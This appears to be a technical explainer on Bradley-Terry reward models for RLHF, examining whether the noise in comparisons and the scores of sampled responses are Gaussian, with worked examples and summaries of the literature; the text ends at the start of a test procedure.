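# Bradley-Terry Reward Models: Are Their Reward Distributions Approximately Gaussian?

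## Bradley-Terry reward models and four meanings of "reward distribution"

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a language model's response and outputs a single number, the score, which estimates how much people would like the response. The network learns from human choices between pairs of responses, using a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses and to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

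A reward model's score comes without an error bar, which is needed to judge whether one response is better than another. Many methods supply one by treating the reward as Gaussian, because a mean and a variance then describe it completely. But "the reward" refers to different things in different methods. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a Gaussian for the value that people attach to a response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider a Gaussian for a developer's uncertainty about the right score. Whether the reward distribution is approximately Gaussian therefore depends on which distribution is meant, and there are at least four candidates. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what the model computes and what its training data can determine.

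### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to Reddit posts, the researchers took summaries of each post from several sources (the current model, the initial model, the human-written summary, and various baselines) and asked hired evaluators to pick the better of two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, collected comparisons faster by having labelers rank 4 to 9 responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses produces K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and when the team shuffled them all into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. The team then switched to processing all pairs from a prompt together.

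Whatever the format, each record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It omits the strength of the preference, so preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, as Hahami and colleagues point out.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such records into numbers. In its original form every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

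P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so the usual version writes each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, works through the algebra, which amounts to dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

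Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. Its input, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, is called the margin. Under this formula, the margin equals the log odds that a judge prefers A.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made, averaged over the dataset:

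loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose two responses to a prompt have scores 2 and 1. Their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, of being picked. If the judge picks that response, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the judge picks the other, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

When the model assigns the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, a judgement for that response pushes the margin up with a gradient of size 0.27, the probability assigned to the other outcome. A judgement for the second response pushes the margin down with a gradient of size 0.73. Over many judgements of the same pair, these pushes cancel exactly when judges pick the first response 73% of the time, so the fitted margin corresponds to how often judges prefer that response.

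A margin of 1 is a fairly weak preference. Two independent judges who each follow the 0.73 probability would agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The training labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed about 73% of the time, which would correspond to a margin of roughly 1.6 if every pair had the same margin. Real pairs vary, so 1.6 is only a rough guide to scale.

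### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves it gives the same pick.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the average,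 over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. The objective is then

average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the price of moving away. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

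At this objective's known optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Suppose the reference model generates the earlier responses, with scores 2 and 1, equally often. The optimal policy generates the better one 2.7 times as often when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. The size of the margin therefore strongly affects the optimal policy, although it is irrelevant to best-of-n.

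### Why only margins carry meaning

Add 100 to both scores in the example. They become 102 and 101, the margin is still 1, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Replace every score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x by r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so

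(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the loss on every pair stays what it was. No quantity of such data can favour one choice of c over another. In the vocabulary of statistics, margins are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them, and scores are not. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, draw the same conclusion and recommend either imposing a normalisation or reading the scores only through comparisons.

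This affects neither use of the score. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so c(x) doesn't change which one scores highest. In the KL-penalised optimum, exp(c(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

Developers often shift all rewards by one constant for convenience. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, shifts them so that the human-written summaries average zero. This sets the overall level but leaves each prompt's offset undetermined.

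Doubling the scores to 4 and 2, however, raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The formula therefore fixes the unit of the scores, and each additional point of margin multiplies the odds by 2.7. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled its scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Rescaling preserves the ranking, but a margin no longer gives the log odds until the scaling is undone. Anyone who wants probabilities from an off-the-shelf reward model should check whether its scores were rescaled.

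The loss leaves the offsets c(x) undetermined, but the offsets a trained network learns can still contain information about helpfulness. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% with the highest reward scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of separately generated responses, which leaves rankings within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in their main analysis, and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three trained on pairwise preferences.

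The likely reason is that the network computes the offset from the same features as everything else, and some of those features are associated with good responses on any prompt. This is a by-product that the training loss does not guarantee. In the same work, a small model that also learned each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley-Terry model selected. The offset is irrelevant when comparing responses to a single prompt, but it is an uncontrolled part of the score when comparing across prompts.

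The cancellation also requires both responses in a pair to share a prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in that restriction and argue for comparisons across prompts. With enough cross-prompt comparisons, rewards would be determined up to a single constant for the whole model.

### One comparison per response

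The Bradley-Terry model began as a way to rate a fixed set of competitors who meet many times, and chatbot leaderboards still use it this way. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, where each model took part in over 26,000 on average. This is ample data for estimating one score per model.

Reward modelling applies the same formula to very different data. Each competitor is now a single response to a single prompt, and in the typical dataset it appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes a number of the order of N log N. For 1,000 responses, that is about 6,900 comparisons, up to a constant factor, and only 500 are available. If each response had a free score of its own, training would drive the two scores in each pair apart without limit,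 because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. These separate scores would also not provide a score for a new response, which is what a reward model is for.

The method still works because all the scores depend on the same weights. Developers take a pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and add a linear layer that computes a weighted sum of them. If the language model is held fixed, the margin is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between two feature lists, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Comparisons between entirely different responses therefore help estimate the same weights. In practice, developers usually adjust the language model too, so the features change during training.

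Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a neural network on top of fixed features predicts preference probabilities more and more accurately as comparisons accumulate. This shows that the approach can work in principle, but it guarantees little for any particular dataset, because the error bound shrinks more slowly when there are more features. For a moderately smooth reward function, the bound shrinks roughly like the number of comparisons raised to the power −2/(2+d), where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, that exponent is about −0.0005. Reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs suggests that they do better than this. If so, it is because language-model features have more structure than the theorem assumes. The score of a new response is still an extrapolation, better supported in some regions of the feature space than in others, and you can't tell from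 the score alone which region the response is in.

### Four distributions

A plain reward model assigns each response a single number, which is the same on every run apart from numerical noise. Any distribution must therefore come from varying something else, and the clearest way to separate the four meanings is by what is resampled.

| Distribution | What one draws again | How to get it with a plain reward model |
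|---|---|---|
| Noise in latent utility | The judgement of the same pair | The formula assumes its shape |
| Score distribution | The response to the same prompt | Sample responses and score them |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The preference data and the training run | Add something to the model |
| Spread across annotators | The person who judges | Add something to the model, and usually to the data |

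Latent utility is the unobserved value that a judge attaches to a response at the moment of comparison, equal to the response's score plus some noise. The judge picks the response with the higher latent utility, so a response with a score of 1 can beat one with a score of 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model along these lines, with fixed scores and a random difference in latent utility that follows a logistic distribution centred on the margin. Only the judges' choices are observed, so any claim about the shape of the noise rests on how often judges prefer one response to another.

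The score distribution is the histogram you get when a language model answers one prompt many times, say 1,000, and the reward model scores every answer. It does not involve judges, and it can be wide even if every score is correct, because some answers are better than others. The Bradley-Terry formula takes two responses as given and has no term for how a language model generated them, so the histogram's shape has to be measured. The shape will depend on the prompt, the language model and the sampling settings. Each histogram should cover only one prompt, because the training loss does not fix the constant offset in each prompt's scores. Combining two prompts with identical spreads but offsets of 0 and 10 would give a histogram with two humps separated by the difference in offsets.

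Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right score for a particular response, and more preference data would reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating it, notes that standard reward models output a single score with no estimate of this uncertainty.

The preference probability does not measure how uncertain a reward model is about its scores. A model may output 0.5 for two equally good answers to a common kind of question in its training data, and also for two answers in a language that is rare in that data. Telling these cases apart requires something extra, such as an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues use the term "distributional reward model" in this sense. The offset can distort this measure if it is computed from raw scores. One reward model can score every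 response to a prompt 5 points higher than another while both give the same margins, and in that case the spread of their raw scores does not measure uncertainty about the comparison.

The last meaning is the spread of utilities across annotators. One annotator may consistently prefer short answers while another consistently prefers thorough ones. If half of the annotators value a response at 3 and the other half at 1, the average is 2, a value that no annotator holds. The standard model cannot represent this spread because, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Like the noise in a single person's judgements, the spread is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, which collecting more labels does not remove.

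Annotator spread and comparison noise are the hardest of the four to tell apart. Sun and colleagues interpret the noise in the Bradley-Terry model as the bias of an annotator drawn at random from a population. Under this interpretation, each annotator's choice is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. Another interpretation is that the same annotator would choose differently on different days. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair fits both interpretations equally well. Distinguishing them requires annotator identities and several judgements from each person, preferably including some repeats of the same pair.

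## Is the noise in a comparison Gaussian?

The Bradley-Terry model does not assume Gaussian noise, and independent Gaussian noise cannot produce its formula. Gaussian noise gives a different model, proposed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. The two models predict almost the same probabilities unless one response is much better than the other, and ordinary preference data are not enough to determine the distribution of the noise.

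The noise here is the gap between a response's score and its latent utility. The distribution of scores over sampled responses is separate, and its tails can have any shape, regardless of how the judges behave.

### From noise to a preference curve

Write the latent utility of response A as r(A) + e(A), where r is the score and e is the noise. The judge picks A when r(A) + e(A) is larger than r(B) + e(B), which rearranges to

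e(B) − e(A) < r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the margin. The chance that the judge picks A is therefore the chance that the difference between the two noise terms falls below the margin. The distribution chosen for the noise determines this probability for every margin.

Thurstone chose Gaussian noise. In the simplest version of his model, the noise on every response is independent and has the same standard deviation s. The difference of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian and their variances add, so the difference has standard deviation s√2 and

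P(A over B) = Φ(margin / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of s is only a choice of unit, because doubling s and all the scores leaves every probability unchanged.

The Bradley-Terry formula comes out of the same argument with Gumbel noise, which has the cumulative distribution exp(−exp(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof that amounts to turning the comparison into a race. Let T be a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and mean 1. Then −log T follows the Gumbel distribution, so the latent utility of a response is

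r − log T = −log(T / exp(r))

The judge picks the response with the highest latent utility, which is the one with the smallest T/exp(r). Since exp(r) is the response's strength p, T/exp(r) is itself an exponential waiting time, now with rate p. Each response "finishes" at a random time, stronger responses tend to finish sooner, and the judge picks whichever finishes first. A finishes at time t with density p(A) exp(−p(A)t), and B is still running at that moment with probability exp(−p(B)t). Integrating over t gives

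P(A over B) = ∫ p(A) exp(−p(A)t) exp(−p(B)t) dt = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in its original form. With scores of 2 and 1, the first response wins the race 73% of the time, as before.

Independent Gaussian noise can't produce the Bradley-Terry curve, because the difference of two independent Gaussians is always Gaussian and the formula requires a logistic one. Rescaling doesn't help. Under the logistic curve, the chance of an upset (the judge picking the lower-scoring response) shrinks like exp(−m) as the margin m grows, while under any normal curve it eventually shrinks like exp(−cm²) for some constant c > 0. Correlated noise doesn't help either. Two variables can differ by more than m only if at least one of them is further than m/2 from zero, and for Gaussians of fixed variance that probability also falls too fast to match the logistic. Gaussians do give the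 logistic exactly if the standard deviation of the noise difference varies randomly between comparisons according to one particular distribution, but then the noise over all comparisons is no longer Gaussian.

### How close the two curves are

The logistic and normal curves must be on the same scale for a fair comparison. Dividing margins by 1.702 before applying Φ makes the largest gap between the curves about as small as possible, at 0.0095. In Thurstone's model, this scaling corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 1.20 on each response.

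| Margin | Higher score wins, logistic | Higher score wins, normal | Upset, logistic | Upset, normal | Ratio of upsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.018 | 0.0094 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.999999 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | about 260 |

For margins up to about 2, the choice of curve hardly matters. The agreement rate of OpenAI's labelers implies a typical margin of roughly 1.6, where the curves differ by about half a percentage point. At a margin of 6 they differ by less than a quarter of a point, but the lower-scored answer wins about 1 in 400 comparisons under the logistic curve and about 1 in 4,700 under the Gaussian. That difference matters to anyone who uses a reward model to claim that one answer is almost certainly better.

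The noise distributions look much less alike than the curves do. Skewness measures asymmetry, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. Both are zero for the normal.

| Distribution | Role | Standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Noise on one response, Bradley-Terry | 1.28 | 1.14 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | Difference of two noise terms, Bradley-Terry | 1.81 | 0 | 1.2 |
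| Normal | Both, Thurstone | 1.20 and 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Gumbel noise is more than three standard deviations above its mean about 1.2% of the time, roughly nine times as often as Gaussian noise. It is that far below its mean only about four times in a trillion. If judges had such noise, they would sometimes greatly overrate a mediocre response but almost never underrate a good one by as much.

Subtracting one noise term from another with the same distribution cancels the skew exactly and halves the excess kurtosis. This is why a strongly lopsided noise distribution produces a preference curve so close to the Gaussian one.

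### What pairs reveal about the noise

Pairwise choices are evidence only about the difference between the two noise terms, because only that difference enters the formula. Yellott reviews Adams and Messick's 1957 theorem that a model with independent noise matches Bradley-Terry on all pairs if and only if the noise difference is logistic. Gumbel noise satisfies this condition, but so do other distributions.

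The simplest alternative is the Gumbel distribution flipped left to right. It produces the same logistic difference, so paired comparisons can't show whether judges are more prone to excessive enthusiasm or excessive disappointment. Laha constructed a stranger alternative in 1964, with a formula that fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Even more distributions are possible if the noise in the two responses need not be independent. A judge in a generous mood may add the same random amount to both responses, and this amount can have any distribution because it cancels in the comparison, just as a prompt's offset does. Tsai notes in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* that even among purely Gaussian models, the representation behind such judgements is not unique.

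The Gaussian case is the exception because pairwise choices can determine the shape of the noise. Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference of two independent variables is normal, both must be normal. So if choices followed Thurstone's curve exactly and the noise were independent, the noise would have to be Gaussian. Choices that followed the Bradley-Terry curve exactly would rule out independent Gaussian noise but would not determine the noise's actual shape.

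Choices among three responses reveal more about the noise than choices between two. Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that reproduces the Bradley-Terry rule for both pairs and triples. For triples, the rule says that the probability of choosing a response is its strength divided by the sum of the three strengths. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's Choice Axiom gives the same rule for sets of any size. If three responses have scores 2, 1 and 1, the judge picks the response with score 2 57.6% of the time with Gumbel noise and 61.7% with flipped Gumbel noise, although the two models agree on every pair. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.20 gives about 58.4%. The Gumbel result still holds, but in a later note Yellott disproved his own conjecture that it extends to every noise distribution, by showing that two different types of noise agree on all choices among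 three objects.

Reward-model datasets rarely use this. The rankings by OpenAI's labelers included top choices from larger sets, but the standard loss scores each pair separately and doesn't use those choices.

Yellott also looked for a principle that could have led Thurstone to Gumbel noise. Suppose a person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by log k, so the shift is the same for every drink. The highest of k Gaussian draws varies less than a single draw, so the favourite drink would be chosen more often as k grew.

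The argument is neat, but it's weak evidence about people who judge text because it requires independent noise on copies that nobody can tell apart. A judge would presumably value two indistinguishable cups equally. Thurstone regarded the Gaussian as provisional. In a passage from his 1927 paper that Yellott quotes, Thurstone proposed checking the discrepancies between predicted and observed choices and trying triangular and other distributions.

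### Can data tell the curves apart?

A single pair of items can't distinguish the models, because each can match any preference rate with some margin. The test needs three items. Given the rates at which judges prefer A to B and B to C, each model predicts the rate at which they prefer A to C.

Suppose A beats B 73.1% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39, so A beats C 88.1% of the time. Under Thurstone the margins add on the normal scale, which gives 89.1%. Yellott discusses a third model, by Dawkins (1969), in which each option has a threshold and a person's level of excitation varies randomly. The person picks the option whose threshold is exceeded, picks at random if both are, and starts again if neither is. In this model the chance that C beats A is twice the product of the chances that B beats A and that C beats B, so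 A beats C 85.5% of the time.

Separating 88.1% from 89.1% by two standard errors takes about 4,000 judgements of A against C, even if the other two rates are known exactly. A typical preference dataset has one judgement per pair. Pooling judgements across pairs helps, but it mixes any error in the scores with the error in the curve.

Published results are consistent with this arithmetic. In 1959, Luce published a table in which his axiom and Thurstone's model gave virtually identical predictions for pairs. Dawkins reported a large amount of pairwise data, and Yellott observes that all three models fit it very well.

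Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, showed that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models belong to one family. The family extends the race described above to a competition in which the first player to score r points wins, and each player's waiting time for r points follows a gamma distribution. With r = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry race. As r grows, each player's total time becomes a sum of many small waits, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian, which leads to Thurstone's model. Values of r in between give a continuous range of curves, and nothing about human judgement implies that r should be 1.

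Stern addressed the empirical question in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), where "linear" means that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) cites Stern's paper and 1967 work by Chambers and Cox for the conclusion that the fitted logistic and normal models are usually very similar in practice. Similar fits are weak evidence about the tails, though, because upsets at large margins are rare under both models. Both can fit a dataset well even if it contains almost no information about whether the upset rate at a margin of 6 is 0.25% or 0.02%.

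### Where the Gaussian claim comes from

Some papers on language models nevertheless attribute Gaussian noise to Bradley-Terry. An appendix to *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) states that the model assumes each player's performance follows a Gaussian centred on the player's score. The appendix correctly derives a win probability from this assumption using the error function (erf, which is Φ in another notation), but the result is Thurstone's model.

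The appendix then replaces erf with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, for the case where "the distribution is logistic". This works if the difference in performance is logistic, but the difference between two independent logistic performances is not. With equal variances the tanh expression reduces to the usual σ(margin), so Sun ends up with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and the mistake affects only its derivation. A reader who relied on that derivation could still compute the wrong error bars by using Gaussian performances, which are not part of the trained model.

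Sun and colleagues correct this in their later paper. Gaussian performances give the erf curve, which they identify as Thurstone's, and Gumbel performances of equal scale give the tanh curve and therefore the Bradley-Terry model. They say tanh is preferred because it is mathematically convenient and fits the data better, citing work on chess ratings. On their project page, Sun, Shen and Ton call the erf version a "(pseudo) BT model" and mention an earlier answer to the same question, which left open where the randomness in a comparison comes from.

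Their solution is to treat the noise as annotator bias, so that the randomness comes from choosing the annotator at random. The bias depends on the annotator, the prompt and the response. The share of annotators who prefer A follows the Bradley-Terry formula if the differences between biases are logistic, and Thurstone's formula if they are Gaussian.

If the biases for three responses are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale, the difference in bias between any two of them is logistic. The difference between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences aren't independent, because both contain the bias for response 2.

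The account makes the noise concrete, but the logistic shape is still an assumption about how opinions vary across a population. The project page also gives a looser description, in which the chance of a correct label rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap in true reward grows, at a rate that depends on the annotator's ability. Bradley-Terry is the special case where this rise follows a logistic curve. If annotators differ in ability, their pooled choices will generally not follow one logistic curve, even if each annotator's choices do.

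The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived without latent noise. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the probability of each outcome when two items are equally good, and multiplies it by an exponential factor that grows with the score difference. If the only outcomes are a win and a loss, each starts with probability one half, and the result is the Bradley-Terry formula up to the unit of the scores. The paper also uses a Gaussian prior over the scores, which expresses what one believes about them before seeing any comparisons. This prior keeps the estimated scores from growing without limit, but it doesn't describe the noise in a judgement. A statement that a Bradley-Terry method "assumes Gaussian rewards" may refer to such a prior.

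### Choosing between a logistic and a normal curve

The choice between a logistic and a normal curve matters little for ranking responses, since both rise with the margin and give the same order for a fixed set of scores. Training a new model with the other curve could change the scores, but the closest large experiment with reward models suggests, indirectly, that the exact curve isn't crucial. In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with ordinary classifiers, which label each response as good or bad on its own. According to the project page, the classifiers performed comparably in most experiments and did better when labels were scarce or noisy. This evidence is indirect because the experiments changed the training objective, not just the curve.

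The logistic and normal curves respond differently to bad labels. Suppose a model gives one response a margin of 6 over another, but an annotator mistakenly picks the other. The logistic loss is 6.0, and its gradient with respect to the margin has size 1.0. With the normal curve, scaled by 1.702, the loss is 8.5 and the gradient has size 2.2. The logistic gradient can never exceed 1, while the normal one keeps growing as the margin widens, so a few careless labels on easy pairs can affect a model more if it is trained with the normal curve. This is a good reason to keep the logistic as a default, whatever the shape of the judges' noise.

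Careless labels also limit how far either model's tail can be trusted. If 2% of labels are random clicks, half of them will pick the worse response, so the upset rate can't fall below 1% however large the margin. At a margin of 6, the logistic model would then predict upsets in 1.2% of comparisons and the normal model in 1.0%. Without an allowance for random clicks, the two predictions differ by a factor of twelve, and both are far too low for data that contains such clicks.

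The normal curve is more convenient than the logistic curve when other quantities in a calculation are Gaussian, because the variances of independent Gaussians add. This helps methods that learn a separate variance for each response. A developer with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also use the normal curve by dividing the model's margins by 1.702 and applying the normal CDF, Φ, which changes any preference probability by less than 0.01.

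The conversion is less safe when the size of the margin matters. If judges pick the worse of two responses 1% of the time, the margin is 4.6 under the logistic curve and 4.0 under the rescaled normal curve. If the reference model generates the two responses equally often, the optimal policy in KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1 would produce the better response 99 times as often as the worse one with the logistic margin and 52 times as often with the normal margin.

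A score has no error bar, and neither noise distribution provides one. In the Gumbel account, the standard deviation is 1.28 for every response, familiar or unfamiliar, because the unit of the scores fixes it in advance. It describes how much judgements are supposed to vary when the score is right, so it stays the same even when the reward model has badly misjudged a response.

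## Checking whether the scores of sampled responses are Gaussian

In published histograms, the scores of sampled responses to a single prompt are sometimes close to Gaussian and sometimes clearly not. The reported departures are mostly long left tails. The Gaussian assumption is therefore worth checking for the particular prompts, language model and reward model being used.

Each score distribution here is for one prompt, one language model and one reward model, as in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. No score distribution is therefore exactly Gaussian, and the practical question is whether a Gaussian is accurate over the range of scores that sampling reaches.

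### Reasons to expect a Gaussian

The best argument for Gaussian scores comes from the network's last layer. The standard reward model's score is a weighted sum of the language model's features plus a constant (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *When Distance Distracts*), and this sum usually has thousands of terms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term.

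The approximation is generally worse when the terms are more dependent. Suppose each term has a skewness of 2, which is very lopsided. The sum of k independent terms with equal variance has a skewness of 2/√k, so 4,096 of them would give a skewness of 0.03. But all the features describe the same text, and many of them are correlated. If they behave like ten independent terms, the skewness is 0.63, which is easy to see in a histogram.

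Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, also appeal to the central limit theorem. Their method determines when to stop sampling responses to a prompt, and they assume that the scores are independent draws from one normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Sampling more responses makes the average score more nearly Gaussian but doesn't change the distribution of individual scores, so the theorem can support this assumption only if it applies to the sum inside the network that produces each score. They also give a computational reason, that the normal is the only continuous distribution with an efficient optimal stopping rule of the kind they use. This is a fair reason to choose the normal, but it doesn't show that the scores are Gaussian.

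### Reasons to expect something else

The central limit theorem fails when one feature accounts for much of the variation. Suppose a language model refuses a borderline request half the time and the reward model scores refusals much higher, so the scores form two groups. If each group is Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the histogram has two peaks only when the group means are more than two standard deviations apart. At that distance, the difference between refusing and answering accounts for half the variance of the scores. A smaller difference produces a single flat-topped peak that is still not Gaussian.

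The scores of correct and incorrect answers could also form separate peaks, but Xie and colleagues' measurements suggest that they would often separate less easily than those of refusals and harmful answers. They compared the features of chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Reasoning pairs, where the rejected response may contain a single logical error, had the closest features, while safety and chat pairs were much farther apart. The margin between two scores is a weighted sum of the differences in features, so two responses with nearly identical features can't have very different scores unless the weights are large.

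If a language model nearly always answers an easy question well, most scores lie close to the best achievable score, and the occasional failure falls far below them. The histogram then has a long left tail with no matching right tail.

Length can produce skew in the other direction. Suppose response lengths have a skewness of 2, and the score is the sum of a Gaussian part and an independent part proportional to length. The skewness of the score is then 2ρ³, where ρ is the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 0.5 gives a skewness of 0.25, which few people would notice, but a correlation of 0.8 gives about 1. A limit on output length can also cut off many responses at the same point, creating a separate group of unfinished answers with low scores.

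### Why pooled scores prove little

Checking one large histogram pooled over many prompts takes less work than checking each prompt, but it doesn't test whether each prompt's scores are Gaussian. The pooled histogram depends partly on the prompts' arbitrary offsets, and a mixture of Gaussians is generally not Gaussian, even when all the offsets are zero.

Pooling scores across prompts can make Gaussian scores look clearly non-Gaussian. Suppose the scores for every prompt are exactly Gaussian with mean zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for half the prompts and 3 for the other half. The pooled scores then have an excess kurtosis of 1.9, whereas a Gaussian has 0. Pooling can also hide non-Gaussian scores. Suppose the scores for each prompt take only two values, one point above and one point below the prompt's average, and the averages follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 3. The scores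 for each prompt are far from Gaussian, but the pooled scores have an excess kurtosis of −0.02 and look almost perfectly Gaussian.

Subtracting each prompt's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before pooling removes most of this problem if each prompt has many responses. With only three responses, no standardised score can exceed 1.15, whatever the true distribution, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation it is divided by. Even with many responses, left skew in some prompts' scores can cancel right skew in others' when they are pooled. It's safer to compute the skewness and kurtosis separately for each prompt and look at how they vary.

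### Which responses the training data compared

The score distribution also depends on which responses annotators compared in the reward model's training data. If human choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, this dependence would disappear with enough data, because the same score differences would fit every pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) proves that the dependence remains when choices don't follow the formula, even with unlimited data.

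The reason is that each response has only one score, which has to fit many comparisons. Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one. Changing the mix of responses changes these averages, and therefore the scores.

One of their examples has three annotators, each with a consistent ranking of responses A, B and C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all three responses are equally common in the training data, each wins half its comparisons on average and all three get the same score. If C instead makes up 80% of the sampled responses, and A and B 10% each, most of A's comparisons are against C, which usually beats it, while B usually beats C. B's best-fitting score is then 0.96 higher than A's,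 so the model predicts that an annotator prefers B to A 72% of the time, although only a third of annotators do.

This proof assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model shares weights across responses, which adds further compromises. In either case, two reward models trained with the same annotators but different sampled responses can produce differently shaped score histograms for the same new answers. The result of a check on one reward model therefore may not hold for its successor, even if the prompts and the language model stay the same.

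### A test procedure

The check should start with a few dozen prompts from the intended use and about 1,000 responses to each, sampled with the application's settings. The record for each response should include its length, whether it is a refusal, whether it hit the length limit, and, if checkable, whether it is correct. Duplicates should stay in the sample so that each response counts as often as the language model writes it.

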